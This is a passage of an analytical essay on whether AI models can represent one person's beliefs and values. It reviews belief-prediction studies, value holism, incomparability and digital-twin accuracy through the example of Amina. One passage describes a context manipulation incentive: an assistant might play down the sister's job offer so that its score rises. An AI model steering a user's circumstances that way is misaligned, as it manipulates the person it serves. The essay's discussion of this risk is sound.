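A list of beliefs can also mislead by being too consistent. People do hold beliefs that contradict each other, which seems to be a problem for the view that interpretation requires consistency. *Problems of Rationality* answers that a mind can contain several partly independent groups of beliefs, so a person can accept each of two contradictory claims without ever putting them together. Amina might trust doctors completely when she reads about vaccines and not at all when she thinks about her mother. If the assistant deletes one of these beliefs as an error, the list will describe her less accurately, even though it is more consistent.

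### How many combinations are there?

Thirty yes-or-no beliefs can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. An assistant can easily store Amina's thirty answers, but knowing what they mean together is harder. If the significance of every belief depended on all the others, the assistant could not work out what her answers imply by adding up what each implies alone. It would need to have learned about her particular combination. With 33 beliefs there are 8.6 billion combinations, more than the number of people alive, so even data on everyone would leave some combinations without an example.

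In practice, most beliefs probably depend closely on only a few others. If each of the thirty depended on just three, there would be eight backgrounds to consider for each belief, or a manageable 240 in total. Quine allows for something like this. He says that people faced with a surprising experience may revise only the statement that there are brick houses on Elm Street and a few related ones, because they tend to disturb the whole system as little as possible. *On Fodor's Problem* takes a similar view of relevance. It argues that there is no reason in principle why the problem of relevance can't be solved, and aims to "divide and conquer" it.

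I expect this to be right about most of what an assistant does. But the assistant has to know which three beliefs matter, and they differ between people. Amina's view of hospitals depends on her mother and her faith, while a neighbour who uses the same words may be thinking of a news report and a friend who works as a nurse.

People's beliefs are also correlated, so many of the billion combinations rarely occur, and an assistant may be able to guess the missing beliefs from the ones on the list. A language model can also read a whole conversation instead of a list, and there Amina's remark about hospitals appears next to the story about her mother. Researchers have tested both possibilities on real people.

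### Can an assistant infer the missing beliefs?

For *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 Americans how strongly they agreed with 64 statements. Answers on quite different subjects were often correlated. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society. The correlation was 0.58, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

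That is a strong correlation for two opinions with so little in common, but it leaves many exceptions. If both were yes-or-no questions and people were evenly split on each, a correlation of 0.58 would mean that the two answers matched for 79% of people. An assistant that inferred one answer from the other would be wrong about the remaining 21%.

Ma and Powell then showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a person's answers to three or eight survey statements and asked it to predict their answer to another on a five-point scale. When the statements were similar in meaning to the one being predicted, GPT-4o was right about 44% of the time with three answers and 45% with eight, compared with 29% by chance. When the statements were on dissimilar subjects, it was right 40% and 42% of the time. Statistical models trained on the survey itself did only a few points better, so GPT-4o was using most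 of the predictive information in those answers.

This is good evidence that language models do more than match similar sentences. But the researchers chose the dissimilar statements by checking which ones correlated most strongly with the target in the human data, so GPT-4o didn't have to find the relevant beliefs itself, which is the step Fodor thought so mysterious.

GPT-4o also exaggerated how closely beliefs go together. Its estimated correlations followed the same pattern as the real ones but clustered near −1 and 1, while the real ones ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. Some of this exaggeration comes from the method, because the model gave a single answer for each level of agreement with another statement, while real people's answers vary. But an assistant acting for one person has a similar problem, because it usually has to act on a single best guess. If it learns that Amina is religious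 and infers the rest of her opinions from that, it may represent her as a more typical believer than she is.

A longer record of someone's beliefs helps less than one might hope. In *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) used votes from Debate.org, a website where people debated topics from abortion to whether Batman could beat Spider-Man. They trained a model to position beliefs close together when the same people tend to hold them. They then averaged the positions of each person's beliefs and predicted that the person would take the side of a new debate nearest to that average. The predictions were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

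This method is about as pure a list as anyone could build. The belief that there is no God has the same position for everybody who holds it, and taking an average throws away any information about how one of a person's beliefs affects another. It worked better for people with longer voting records and worse for people whose beliefs were widely spread. Lee and colleagues found that what mattered most was the relative distance to the two sides:

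*d*\* = (*d*ₘₐₓ − *d*ₘᵢₙ) / *d*ₘᵢₙ

Here *d*ₘᵢₙ is the person's distance from the nearer side and *d*ₘₐₓ their distance from the further one. People chose the nearer side about half the time when *d*\* was close to 0, and almost always when it was around 1.5. Their choices were fairly predictable on questions about religion and philosophy, but not on sport and games. When both sides were far from anything the person had voted on, prediction accuracy fell towards 50%.

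Holism may not explain all the errors. A vote about Batman may not express much of a belief, and a better model might make fewer errors with the same votes. Still, correlations seem to help most with people who hold familiar combinations of beliefs on familiar subjects, so Amina's assistant may need help with unfamiliar combinations or subjects.

Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, tested whether knowing some of a person's beliefs helps a model predict the others when it already has demographic details such as age, sex and education. For 5,775 users of the same website, they gave nine small open models the earliest 80% of each user's beliefs, a demographic profile, both or neither, and asked them to predict the remaining beliefs. They removed earlier beliefs that were nearly identical to the ones being predicted. Guessing scores about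 50 and perfect prediction scores 100.

| Information about the user | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| Demographic profile | 56.0 |
| Earlier beliefs | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

Half a point is a surprisingly small advantage for a record that averaged 16 beliefs per person. However, the demographic profiles included political and religious ideology, and labels like "libertarian" or "agnostic" summarize many of a person's beliefs more than they describe their background. This is probably part of the reason the profiles did so well on politics and religion. Earlier beliefs were more useful on subjects with no convenient label, such as sport, entertainment, cars and travel. The models were also small, and the best reached 63.5 with both kinds of information, so a current assistant might do considerably better.

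Earlier survey research described by Ma and Powell found a clearer advantage for a person's previous answers over demographics. But the surveys asked many similar questions, so a model could do well by repeating the answer to the most similar one. Together, these results suggest that a stored belief is very useful when it is closely related to the question, and only slightly more useful than a demographic profile when it isn't.

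### Does a whole conversation work better than a list?

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use a person's own explanation of what they think. They recruited more than 120 people and kept 54 after quality checks. Participants filled in a questionnaire about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (rules on what can be built where). A chatbot also interviewed them, asking 8 to 20 questions and following up on the reasons they gave.

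The resulting benchmark has 1,742 items of two kinds. In 356, a model reads part of someone's interview and infers a present belief, such as whether more reliable technology would make the person more or less favourable to surveillance cameras. In the other 1,386, it predicts how new conditions would change the person's opinion or the weight they give to a reason. For example, it predicts what the person would think if the cameras' footage were kept for only two days and checked only after a problem.

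People do not always repeat their answers, so expecting a model to be right every time would be unfair. Li and colleagues therefore asked people the same questions again 14 days later and measured how closely their answers matched. They treated this test-retest consistency as a ceiling on how well any model could do.

| | Present beliefs | Changes in belief |
|---|---|---|
| People repeating their own answers | 84.8% | 85.7% |
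| Best model or system | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o with their interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o with demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 65.8% | 58.2% |

The best system scored about 7 points below the ceiling on present beliefs and 17 points below it on changes in belief. The ceiling is rather uncertain because it rests on only 13 people, with confidence intervals of roughly 80% to 90% for both tasks. A lower ceiling could make the 7-point gap much smaller, but it would not close the 17-point gap.

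A high score for changes is also easier to get than it looks, because a prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale. Giving everyone the most common answer scored 58%, about the same as GPT-5-mini and several other models scored using the interviews. Those models were much better than this method at predicting which way an opinion would move, so the interviews did give them some information about the person, but less than a score near 60% might suggest.

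The interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on present beliefs by 16 points over demographics alone, a much bigger improvement than Malone and colleagues got from scattered votes. A conversation about a topic, with reasons, seems to help far more than a handful of separate opinions. Davidson would have predicted roughly this, since reasons show how the person's beliefs fit together.

But nearly all of the improvement in predicting present beliefs disappeared when the interview was about a different topic. Perhaps someone's views on surveillance cameras reveal little about their views on housing, in which case beliefs depend mainly on closely related beliefs and no reader could do much better. Or perhaps the interview does reveal something more general, such as how far the person trusts officials, and the model fails to use it. Li and colleagues prefer the second explanation and conclude that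 models match related material within a topic without forming a consistent picture of the person. Their results don't show which explanation is right, because the human scores come from people repeating their own answers. A better comparison would be with a human who read the same interview and tried to predict the person's views on another topic.

I lean towards a mixture of the two, because Ma and Powell found correlations between distant subjects. Either way, this is a problem for Amina. Her assistant may have years of her messages, but the ones that explain her distrust of hospitals could be in an argument with her sister or a conversation about a funeral.

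Using more of the interview did not reliably improve predictions either. As Li and colleagues went from five answers to the full transcript, accuracy on present beliefs rose by about 5 points, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy on changes in belief hardly improved. People often gave their decisive reasons early, and removing or moving those answers hurt predictions more than replacing later ones with unrelated text. On two of the three topics, longer transcripts made a model more confident in its wrong predictions.

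Many assistants choose a few memories to use by similarity. A system that did this with a person's answers, retrieving the five exchanges that looked most relevant, predicted 52% of changes correctly, compared with 60% when it also had the full transcript. Five answers were about as good as the full transcript in the other test, so the lower score may be due more to choosing the wrong five by similarity than to having only five.

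The models' most common mistake was predicting that an opinion wouldn't change. On healthcare, GPT-4o was only 49% accurate at predicting whether an opinion would change, but when it correctly predicted a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. Quine thought that people revise their beliefs as little as possible, and these models seem to predict even less revision than actually occurs.

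These were people's own predictions about hypothetical policies, and Li and colleagues warn that participants may simplify or rationalise their reasons. A real event could change someone's mind in ways they did not foresee. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may detect more. But if Amina's assistant makes the same kind of mistake, it will keep steering her father away from hospitals after his hip has healed, when she may already have changed her mind.

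## Can context-dependent and incomparable values be formalised?

Amina's assistant could know everything she believes about hospitals and still be unable to score her options, because her reasons depend on one another much as her beliefs do. A fact that counts in favour of keeping her father at home this year may count against it next year. She may also find that neither of two arrangements is better, but that they aren't equally good either. Some writers on AI conclude from cases like these that no formal model can fully represent what people value, but they are usually criticising the simplest kind of model, which adds up the merits of each option to give a single score.

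### Reasons that change sides

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy defends the holism of reasons, the view that a consideration that favours an act in one situation may be irrelevant or count against it in another. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose you believe that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision. The same appearance now gives you a reason to think the thing is blue, and no reason at all, not even an outweighed one, to think it is red. Dancy thinks reasons for action work the same way. A law against something is usually a reason not to do it, but it may give a protester a reason to do it.

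The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses a funny remark to show how context can change the force of a reason. The humour is a reason to make the remark if the audience will enjoy it, so a receptive audience is an enabler. If the remark is also offensive, the humour may be no reason at all, so the offence is a defeater. If the mood is too sombre, the humour can be a stronger reason than usual.

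G. E. Moore similarly held in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic. For example, a crime and the pain of punishment are both bad, but a punished crime may be better than an unpunished one.

Suppose Amina gives each of two care arrangements for her father a rating out of ten. One is home care, where he stays in his own flat and a carer comes in during the day. Her ratings depend on whether her sister lives near enough to check on him at night.

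| | Sister lives nearby | Sister has moved away |
|---|---|---|
| Home care | 8 | 2 |
| Care home | 3 | 6 |
| Difference | +5 | −4 |

An additive model gives each fact its own points and adds them up. The points for having her sister nearby are the same whichever arrangement Amina picks, so they cancel out when the assistant compares the two. The difference between the arrangements' scores would therefore have to be the same in both columns, but Amina's goes from +5 to −4. Changing the points wouldn't fix this, because an additive model always ranks the same arrangement first, wherever her sister lives.

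An interaction term solves the problem. Let *h* be 1 for home care and 0 for the care home, and let *s* be 1 if the sister lives nearby and 0 if she doesn't. Then this formula gives all four ratings:

score = 6 − 4*h* − 3*s* + 9*hs*

Home care and a nearby sister each lower the score, but having both adds 9 points. Moore would probably have assigned those points to the combination, since he thought that the parts of a whole keep their own value. Dancy would say that home care itself counts for more when the sister is nearby, which gives the same total.

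Holism therefore rules out additive scores but not utility functions, because a utility function gives a number to a whole outcome and that number need not be a sum. Expected utility theory, which extends utility functions to gambles, does make an assumption that sounds like additivity, called strong independence. If you prefer *x* to *y*, you must also prefer a gamble between *x* and *z* to a gamble between *y* and *z* at the same odds. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, remark that few people's preferences about proportions of coffee, milk and sugar obey a rule like this. The rule is more plausible for gambles, because a gamble delivers only one of its outcomes rather than a mixture of them.

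### A million terms or a few

With 20 yes-or-no features, a model that let every combination matter in its own way would have 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 terms. Amina will never make enough choices for anyone to estimate them all. If only single features and pairs matter, the number falls to 210, and adding triples raises it to 1,350. Most of these would probably be close to zero, because features like the colour of the front door interact with few others.

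People with good judgement can often tell what matters in a case unlike any they have met. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people could not do this unless a finite number of considerations, enablers and defeaters worked in regular ways, which would limit the interactions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that people learn plenty in other areas without such principles, and that moral skill can fail in utterly new circumstances. Even if the number is finite, it could be very large, such as 1,048,575.

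Dancy denies that good judgement depends on a list of principles, but he describes the result as "manageable complexity". He compares it to knowing the word "and", which is used differently in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". Language models learned to use "and" from examples, without anyone writing down a rule. Perhaps they can also learn from examples how reasons combine. If so, holism would count more against short formulas than against models.

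A more radical holist could say that no finite rule describes how reasons combine. But to call something a reason is to say that it counts in favour of an act, and Selim Berker has pointed out that it is hard to explain what "counting in favour" means if there is no general way in which reasons add up to a verdict.

Many interactions may also come from more basic values. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. He finds it hard not to see some reasons as constant, such as the fact that an act makes an animal suffer. On this view, an assistant that found the more basic reasons might need few or no interaction terms.

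de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a formula for building values out of more basic ones:

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ)

Here *r*(*o*) is what an outcome is worth to the person in itself. Each impact is the difference that the outcome makes to the chance of something else the person values, multiplied by how much that thing matters. Suppose Amina gives 5 points to her father's staying in his own flat, for its own sake, and 18 points to someone reaching him quickly if he falls. In a care home, the chance of quick help is 90%. At home it is also 90% with her sister nearby, but only 40% without her. Compared with the care home, home care is then worth:

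- sister nearby: 5 + 18 × (0.9 − 0.9) = +5
- sister away: 5 + 18 × (0.4 − 0.9) = −4

The table shows these differences, although neither of her two basic values depends on where her sister lives. An assistant that knew those values could also work out what she would think of a neighbour's offer to check on him at night, which she has never considered. People often make such inferences about strangers. De Font-Reaulx, for example, has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom.

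This works when context changes an option's consequences. It works less well if Amina thinks a family that can look after its father has a duty to do so. Where her sister lives would then affect what the family ought to do, regardless of the risk of a fall, and the model would need an interaction term or a rule after all.

A score that varies with context also compares the contexts themselves, which can give an assistant a reason to influence them. Amina's best option scores 8 with her sister nearby and 6 with her sister away. An assistant that maximised the score would therefore do better if the sister stayed, and might play down a job in another city. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a context manipulation incentive. They propose a system that ranks outcomes completely within each context but leaves outcomes in different contexts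 unranked, so that it gains nothing by moving people from one context to another. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

### When neither option is better

In that remedy, a gap in the ranking is useful. People's own rankings also seem to have gaps. Joseph Raz's example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and that doesn't seem right either. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out its general form. For Amina, it might go like this:

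1. Her father's moving in with her is neither better nor worse than a good care home.
2. The same care home with fees 1% lower is better than the care home at full price.
3. The cheaper care home is still not better than his moving in.
4. So his moving in and the full-price home are not equally good, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other.

If all three premises are true, the two options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A single utility function cannot express this because it gives each option a number. If the numbers differ, one option is better, which contradicts the first premise. If they are the same, the cheaper home ranks above moving in, which contradicts the third.

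Recording incomparable options as a near tie would be misleading, because a tie normally means that it hardly matters which option the person gets, as with two brands of tea. If the assistant treated her father's move this way, it might let a 1% discount decide where he lives.

Not everyone accepts that incomparability exists. Perhaps one option is better and Amina doesn't know enough to tell which. A trial month might then settle it. John Broome and others think such cases are vague rather than incomparable. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. Broome also argues that vagueness and incomparability cannot coexist, but his argument relies on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples.

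Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that besides being better, worse or equally good, one option can be "on a par" with another. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative either. Now imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo to somebody clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks that one small difference could not make a comparable pair incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Critics fairly object that reasoning by small steps is risky, since it could also be used to show that losing a single hair never makes anybody bald. Chang calls options "incomparable" only if none of the four relations holds between them, so in her terms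 Amina's two options may be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal.

These disputes matter less to an assistant than one might expect, because a precise tie would misdescribe Amina's options whether they are vague, on a par or incomparable in Chang's stricter sense. It does matter whether the difficulty is ignorance, because the assistant could then help by finding out more. *Beyond Preferences* also cites experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people.

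Assistants usually have no way to learn about these gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the people who supply comparison data generally have to pick one answer and cannot say that two are incomparable. As with hidden context, the information is missing before anyone fits a model. An "I can't decide" button would recover only some of it, because people would also press the button when they don't care which option they get. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models the difference between being unable to compare options and not caring by treating one person as having several priorities, which may favour different options or may give little reason to choose either. Amina might press the same button when choosing between two brands of tea and when deciding about her father's future,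 and an assistant that couldn't tell these cases apart would get one of them badly wrong.

### Ranking only where every function agrees

The standard repair is to replace the single utility function with a set of them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory, already called it "very dubious" to assume that people can rank every pair of options. Robert Aumann later thought this assumption "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", which means that it may be a poor standard for rational people as well as a poor description of real ones. McCarthy and colleagues define the repair as follows, where *U* is the set and *x* ≿ *y* means that *x* is at least as good as *y*:

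*x* ≿ *y* if and only if *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) for every *u* in *U*

Suppose two functions represent Amina, one giving more weight to duty and the other to her work.

| Option | More weight on duty | More weight on work |
|---|---|---|
| Father moves in | 9 | 4 |
| Care home, full fees | 5 | 7 |
| Same home, fees 1% lower | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Care home two hours away | 2 | 3 |

Both functions rank the nearby home higher at the discounted price than at full price, and both rank the distant home last. They differ on whether moving in is better than the nearby home, with or without the discount. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. The assistant can confidently discard the distant home and the full-price one, which leaves moving in and the discounted nearby home.

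The functions don't have to represent duty and work. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions people who are unsure of their future tastes, and decision makers who are in effect several agents, each with their own utility function. If Broome is right, each function could instead be one way of making a vague ranking precise. The same mathematics applies in all these cases, so an assistant could use the set of functions without knowing why Amina can't decide.

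A set of this kind doesn't always exist. McCarthy and colleagues show that independence and a continuity condition guarantee one when the options are gambles over a finite list of outcomes, as Amina's would be. With much larger spaces of options, they are not always enough. The continuity condition excludes people who would pay a fixed price for any chance, however small, of sparing a parent some indignity, but would refuse to pay it if there were no chance. Most people would probably stop paying once the chance became small enough, but somebody who held dignity above any price would need a different representation, such as one that compares options on dignity first and uses money only to break ties.

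A set also doesn't determine how to choose between the two remaining options. The economist Amartya Sen holds that a choice is justified if no alternative is better, so either would do. Raz agrees, because Amina has good reasons for both. She may then commit herself to one of them, which is how Chang thinks people resolve such choices.

An assistant that accepts any option that isn't worse than the current one can still leave Amina worse off after several choices. Suppose it books the care home at a reduced price. It then switches to moving in, which isn't worse, and then to the same care home at full price, which isn't worse than moving in. Each switch was acceptable, but Amina now pays more for the same home. Some decision theorists have used sequences like this to argue that rational agents must have complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent can avoid the trap by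 never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. This seems convincing, though the assistant would have to remember the options Amina gave up as well as the one she chose.

Gambles create another puzzle, which comes from Caspar Hare. Suppose two schemes for supporting carers both depend on the same coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme X | moving in, with a small grant | care home, with a small grant |
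| Scheme Y | care home, no grant | moving in, no grant |

Scheme X looks better, since it offers the same two arrangements at the same odds and adds a grant. But whichever way the coin lands, Amina can't say that X gives her a better result than Y. Hare would choose X. Using a set of utility functions leads to the same choice, because X has a higher average utility under each function. Anyone who builds an assistant on such a set has therefore taken a side in the dispute, perhaps unknowingly.

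### What a ranking leaves out

Amina might say that a care home treats its residents without dignity. She would be both describing and condemning what happens there, for instance that staff discuss residents in front of them and leave the door open while washing them. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates, and "thin" if, like "better", it evaluates without much description. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues classify health, beauty and humour as thick concepts and preference as a thin one.

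Thick concepts are hard to replace with a list of observable features. To judge whether a research paper is novel, a reader has to compare it with what other people in the field already know. Dignity is at least as hard to reduce to such a list, because holism also applies within a single value. A closed door protects Amina's father's dignity while he is washing, but may undermine it if he is frightened at night and calling for someone.

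Utility functions don't record a person's reasons either. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A utility function can give high numbers to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it can't show that she wants the first because she wants the second.

Suppose a company offers Amina a system of cameras and sensors that would let her father live alone safely for half the price of a carer. Her assistant knows that she ranks a carer above a care home. She could have that same ranking because carers are cheaper or because she thinks strangers in a care home would see her father undressed. In the first case she may like the cameras, but in the second she would strongly object to having one in his bathroom.

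Formal models could still represent reasons. De Font-Reaulx suggests a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and probabilities in which a link can record that Miriam values the vaccine for the sake of her health. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps, which they call evaluate, commensurate, then decide. For Amina, separate procedures would first judge each arrangement for dignity, duty, cost and her work. The second step would weigh these considerations against each other only as far as she does in that situation, leaving some pairs of options unranked. The third would use this partial ranking to choose an action.

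The proposal keeps her values separate for longer than a single score does, so her assistant could explain which values favoured which choice. But it is only an outline, and the hard part is the procedures that judge dignity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models might supply a rough version of such concepts, though in 2024 they worried about how well these models could reason with combinations of concepts. Models have since become much better at reasoning, so the more serious difficulty may be whose concept of dignity they use. Definitions of respect varied widely even among 21 people watching a simulated farmer pick apples, and dignity in old age is more personal.

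*Beyond Preferences* is more persuasive about where scores go wrong than about what should replace them. It accepts a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people willingly trade quality against cost or time against comfort. That seems sensible, but an assistant may not notice when a task stops being narrow. For example, ordering groceries is no longer a narrow task if Amina's father comes to stay and his religion forbids some of the food in the basket.

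Raz describes a case in which calculating a price is itself the mistake. Most people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. On his view, refusing to treat companionship and money as exchangeable is part of what makes someone capable of that kind of companionship. He does not think people are indignant because companionship is worth more than the money. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on social convention. Even so, an assistant that put a price on Amina's evenings with her father might appall her, even if it correctly predicted when she would work late.

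### Does it follow that values can't be formalised?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) draws on Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Spizzirri infers that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, because a utility function ranks all options and these values do not allow such a ranking.

Spizzirri draws this inference too quickly. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang distinguishes the lack of a shared unit from the lack of a ranking. No unit measures both a new car and a donation to Oxfam, but the donation may still be morally better. An ordinary utility function needs only a ranking. The lack of a unit does cause trouble for models that depend on the size of the numbers, including those that average over gambles. Spizzirri could reach the conclusion about a single complete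 ranking more safely from the small-improvement argument.

Even then, the conclusion covers only single utility functions. Spizzirri explicitly denies claiming that values cannot be formally represented, and accepts that a model can keep several objectives separate and retain every option that no other option beats on all of them. Spizzirri objects that this postpones the problem, because to act, the system has to apply hidden weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. Spizzirri thinks that applying hidden weights brings back a single utility function, that picking arbitrarily means giving up on alignment, and that asking a person every time would not scale.

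This is a serious objection to Spizzirri's own example, a system that moderates posts by large numbers of people and must balance free expression against safety, accuracy and respect for different cultures. It has less force against a personal assistant. Amina decides where her father will live perhaps once or twice, so asking her is practical. Spizzirri adds that her answer would only be a fact about what she said, and that we can't infer from it what ought to happen. But if the assistant is her delegate, her answer also determines what it may do. Choosing arbitrarily between incomparable options isn't always a failure either, because a person might also do so. But it is a failure if the assistant always favours the same value, because it is then applying a weighting that Amina never gave it.

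A modeller can also easily make almost any set of choices consistent by describing the outcomes more finely. If Amina prefers home care in March and a care home in June, the model can remove the contradiction by replacing "home care" with "home care while my sister lives nearby" and "home care after she has moved". In this sense, holism could never show that formalisation is impossible. But the modeller has no rule for how fine the descriptions should be. If they are fine enough, each option on each day is a different outcome, and every choice is consistent with every other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else explains the purchases perfectly but gives no guidance for the next shopping trip.

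Moral philosophers have met the same problem. Most of them agree that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ factually. This implies that there is an enormous table matching complete descriptions of situations with verdicts. But both sides of the debate about moral principles agree that such a table is not a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing.

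Broome has suggested limiting the descriptions by treating two outcomes as different only if the difference could justify preferring one to the other. For Amina, her sister's move would count, but the day of the week probably wouldn't. This is a good rule, but the assistant can't apply it without knowing what Amina would accept as a reason, and a bare ranking doesn't include that information.

Stating values in words to an assistant based on a language model doesn't avoid these problems. If Amina wrote "protect my father's dignity, and don't let me lose my job", she would have stated the conflict without resolving it. Spizzirri makes the same complaint about instructing a model to be helpful and harmless. In practice, the model resolves such conflicts by tendencies it acquired in training. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) reports that language models made to prioritise one value over another consistently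 put safety above human autonomy. Between fairness and privacy, some expressed no clear preference in more than half of their responses. These are older models and the conflicts were about how to build responsible AI, so the results may not carry over to a family decision. But safety and autonomy also conflict if Amina's father wants to go on cooking for himself, and her instruction doesn't mention that conflict.

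In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object both to bare preferences and to values written as unstructured text. In their example, an assistant has been told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the ideas, and the word "helpful" fits all three. This is a better argument against short slogans than against text. Amina could write two pages with reasons and exceptions, and a current model could follow most of them, but she would still have trouble checking in advance how it would combine them in a new case.

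Their alternative is "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values support or improve on one another. One version represents values as what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, leaving out whatever matters only as a means to something else. In a study that Edelman and colleagues describe, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they said they would look for things like chances for her to talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and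 its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

That is encouraging for a group that needs a shared policy, but it is not evidence that the method represents one person accurately. Edelman and colleagues say it is an open question whether values elicited this way can reliably guide an agent in ways that users would endorse, and in comparing the approaches they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". The interviews could also change the values they are meant to record. Somebody who cites the Bible may mean that God forbids an act, and a list of things to look for would turn that command into one consideration among several. The same could happen to Amina's duty to honour her father.

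The format seems promising for many of her other values. Her assistant might record that she looks for staff who ask her father before they touch him, and for time when he can pray unhurried. From entries like these, it would recognise that the bathroom camera is a problem, which it could not do from any ranking of carers and care homes. The entries would not show how much of her career she would give up for these things, and she may not know that herself.

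## How accurately do current models predict one particular person?

One way to test any record of Amina's values is to see whether a model that has read it can answer questions as she would. A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one real person and answers as that person. Researchers ask the twin and the person the same questions, then compare their answers. Some published results make twins sound nearly perfect and others nearly useless, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers defined success.

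### Why 85% is less than it sounds

In the best-known test, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. GPT-4o then read each transcript and tried to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about politics, religion, family and work, as that person would. The participants took the survey themselves, then took it again two weeks later. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, an announcement from the researchers' own university, GPT-4o matched the participants' first answers 85% as accurately as their own second answers did.

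This doesn't mean that the twins got 85% of the answers right, because the figure is a share of the participants' test-retest consistency, which is itself well below 100%. In November 2026 Park and colleagues published a new version of the study, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in place of GPT-4o. Its results show how much of such a score requires no knowledge of the person:

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | As a share of people's own consistency |
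|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Someone who knows nothing about Amina would therefore score about 75%, so a score of 85% is only about ten points better. It seems fairer to measure improvement from that baseline. Knowing the person could raise accuracy by about 20 points, from 59.3% to 79.5%. The interview alone provided half of this improvement, and adding the person's other survey answers brought it to two-thirds. That is impressive for a model with no special training on these people, but a user who heard "92%" would probably expect more.

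The average also mixes questions about values with questions of fact, such as whether someone has a supervisor at work. Park and colleagues report kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. With the interview alone, the twins' kappa was 0.46 for facts and behaviour but 0.27 for social and moral attitudes. When people answered again two weeks later, the kappa between their own two sets of answers was about 0.62 for both types of question. Adding the survey answers raised the twins' kappa for social and moral attitudes to 0.40, partly because those answers covered similar subjects.

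*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the study compares recorded answers. Nobody who knew the participants judged the twins, and nobody checked whether the twins stayed accurate as the participants changed. The interviews are also private, so outsiders can't check how closely they resemble the survey. Park and colleagues have since compared every interview question with every survey question and removed 27 survey items that were too similar. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, which develops such simulations, but they designed the study and collected the data before founding the company.

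### The Columbia megastudy

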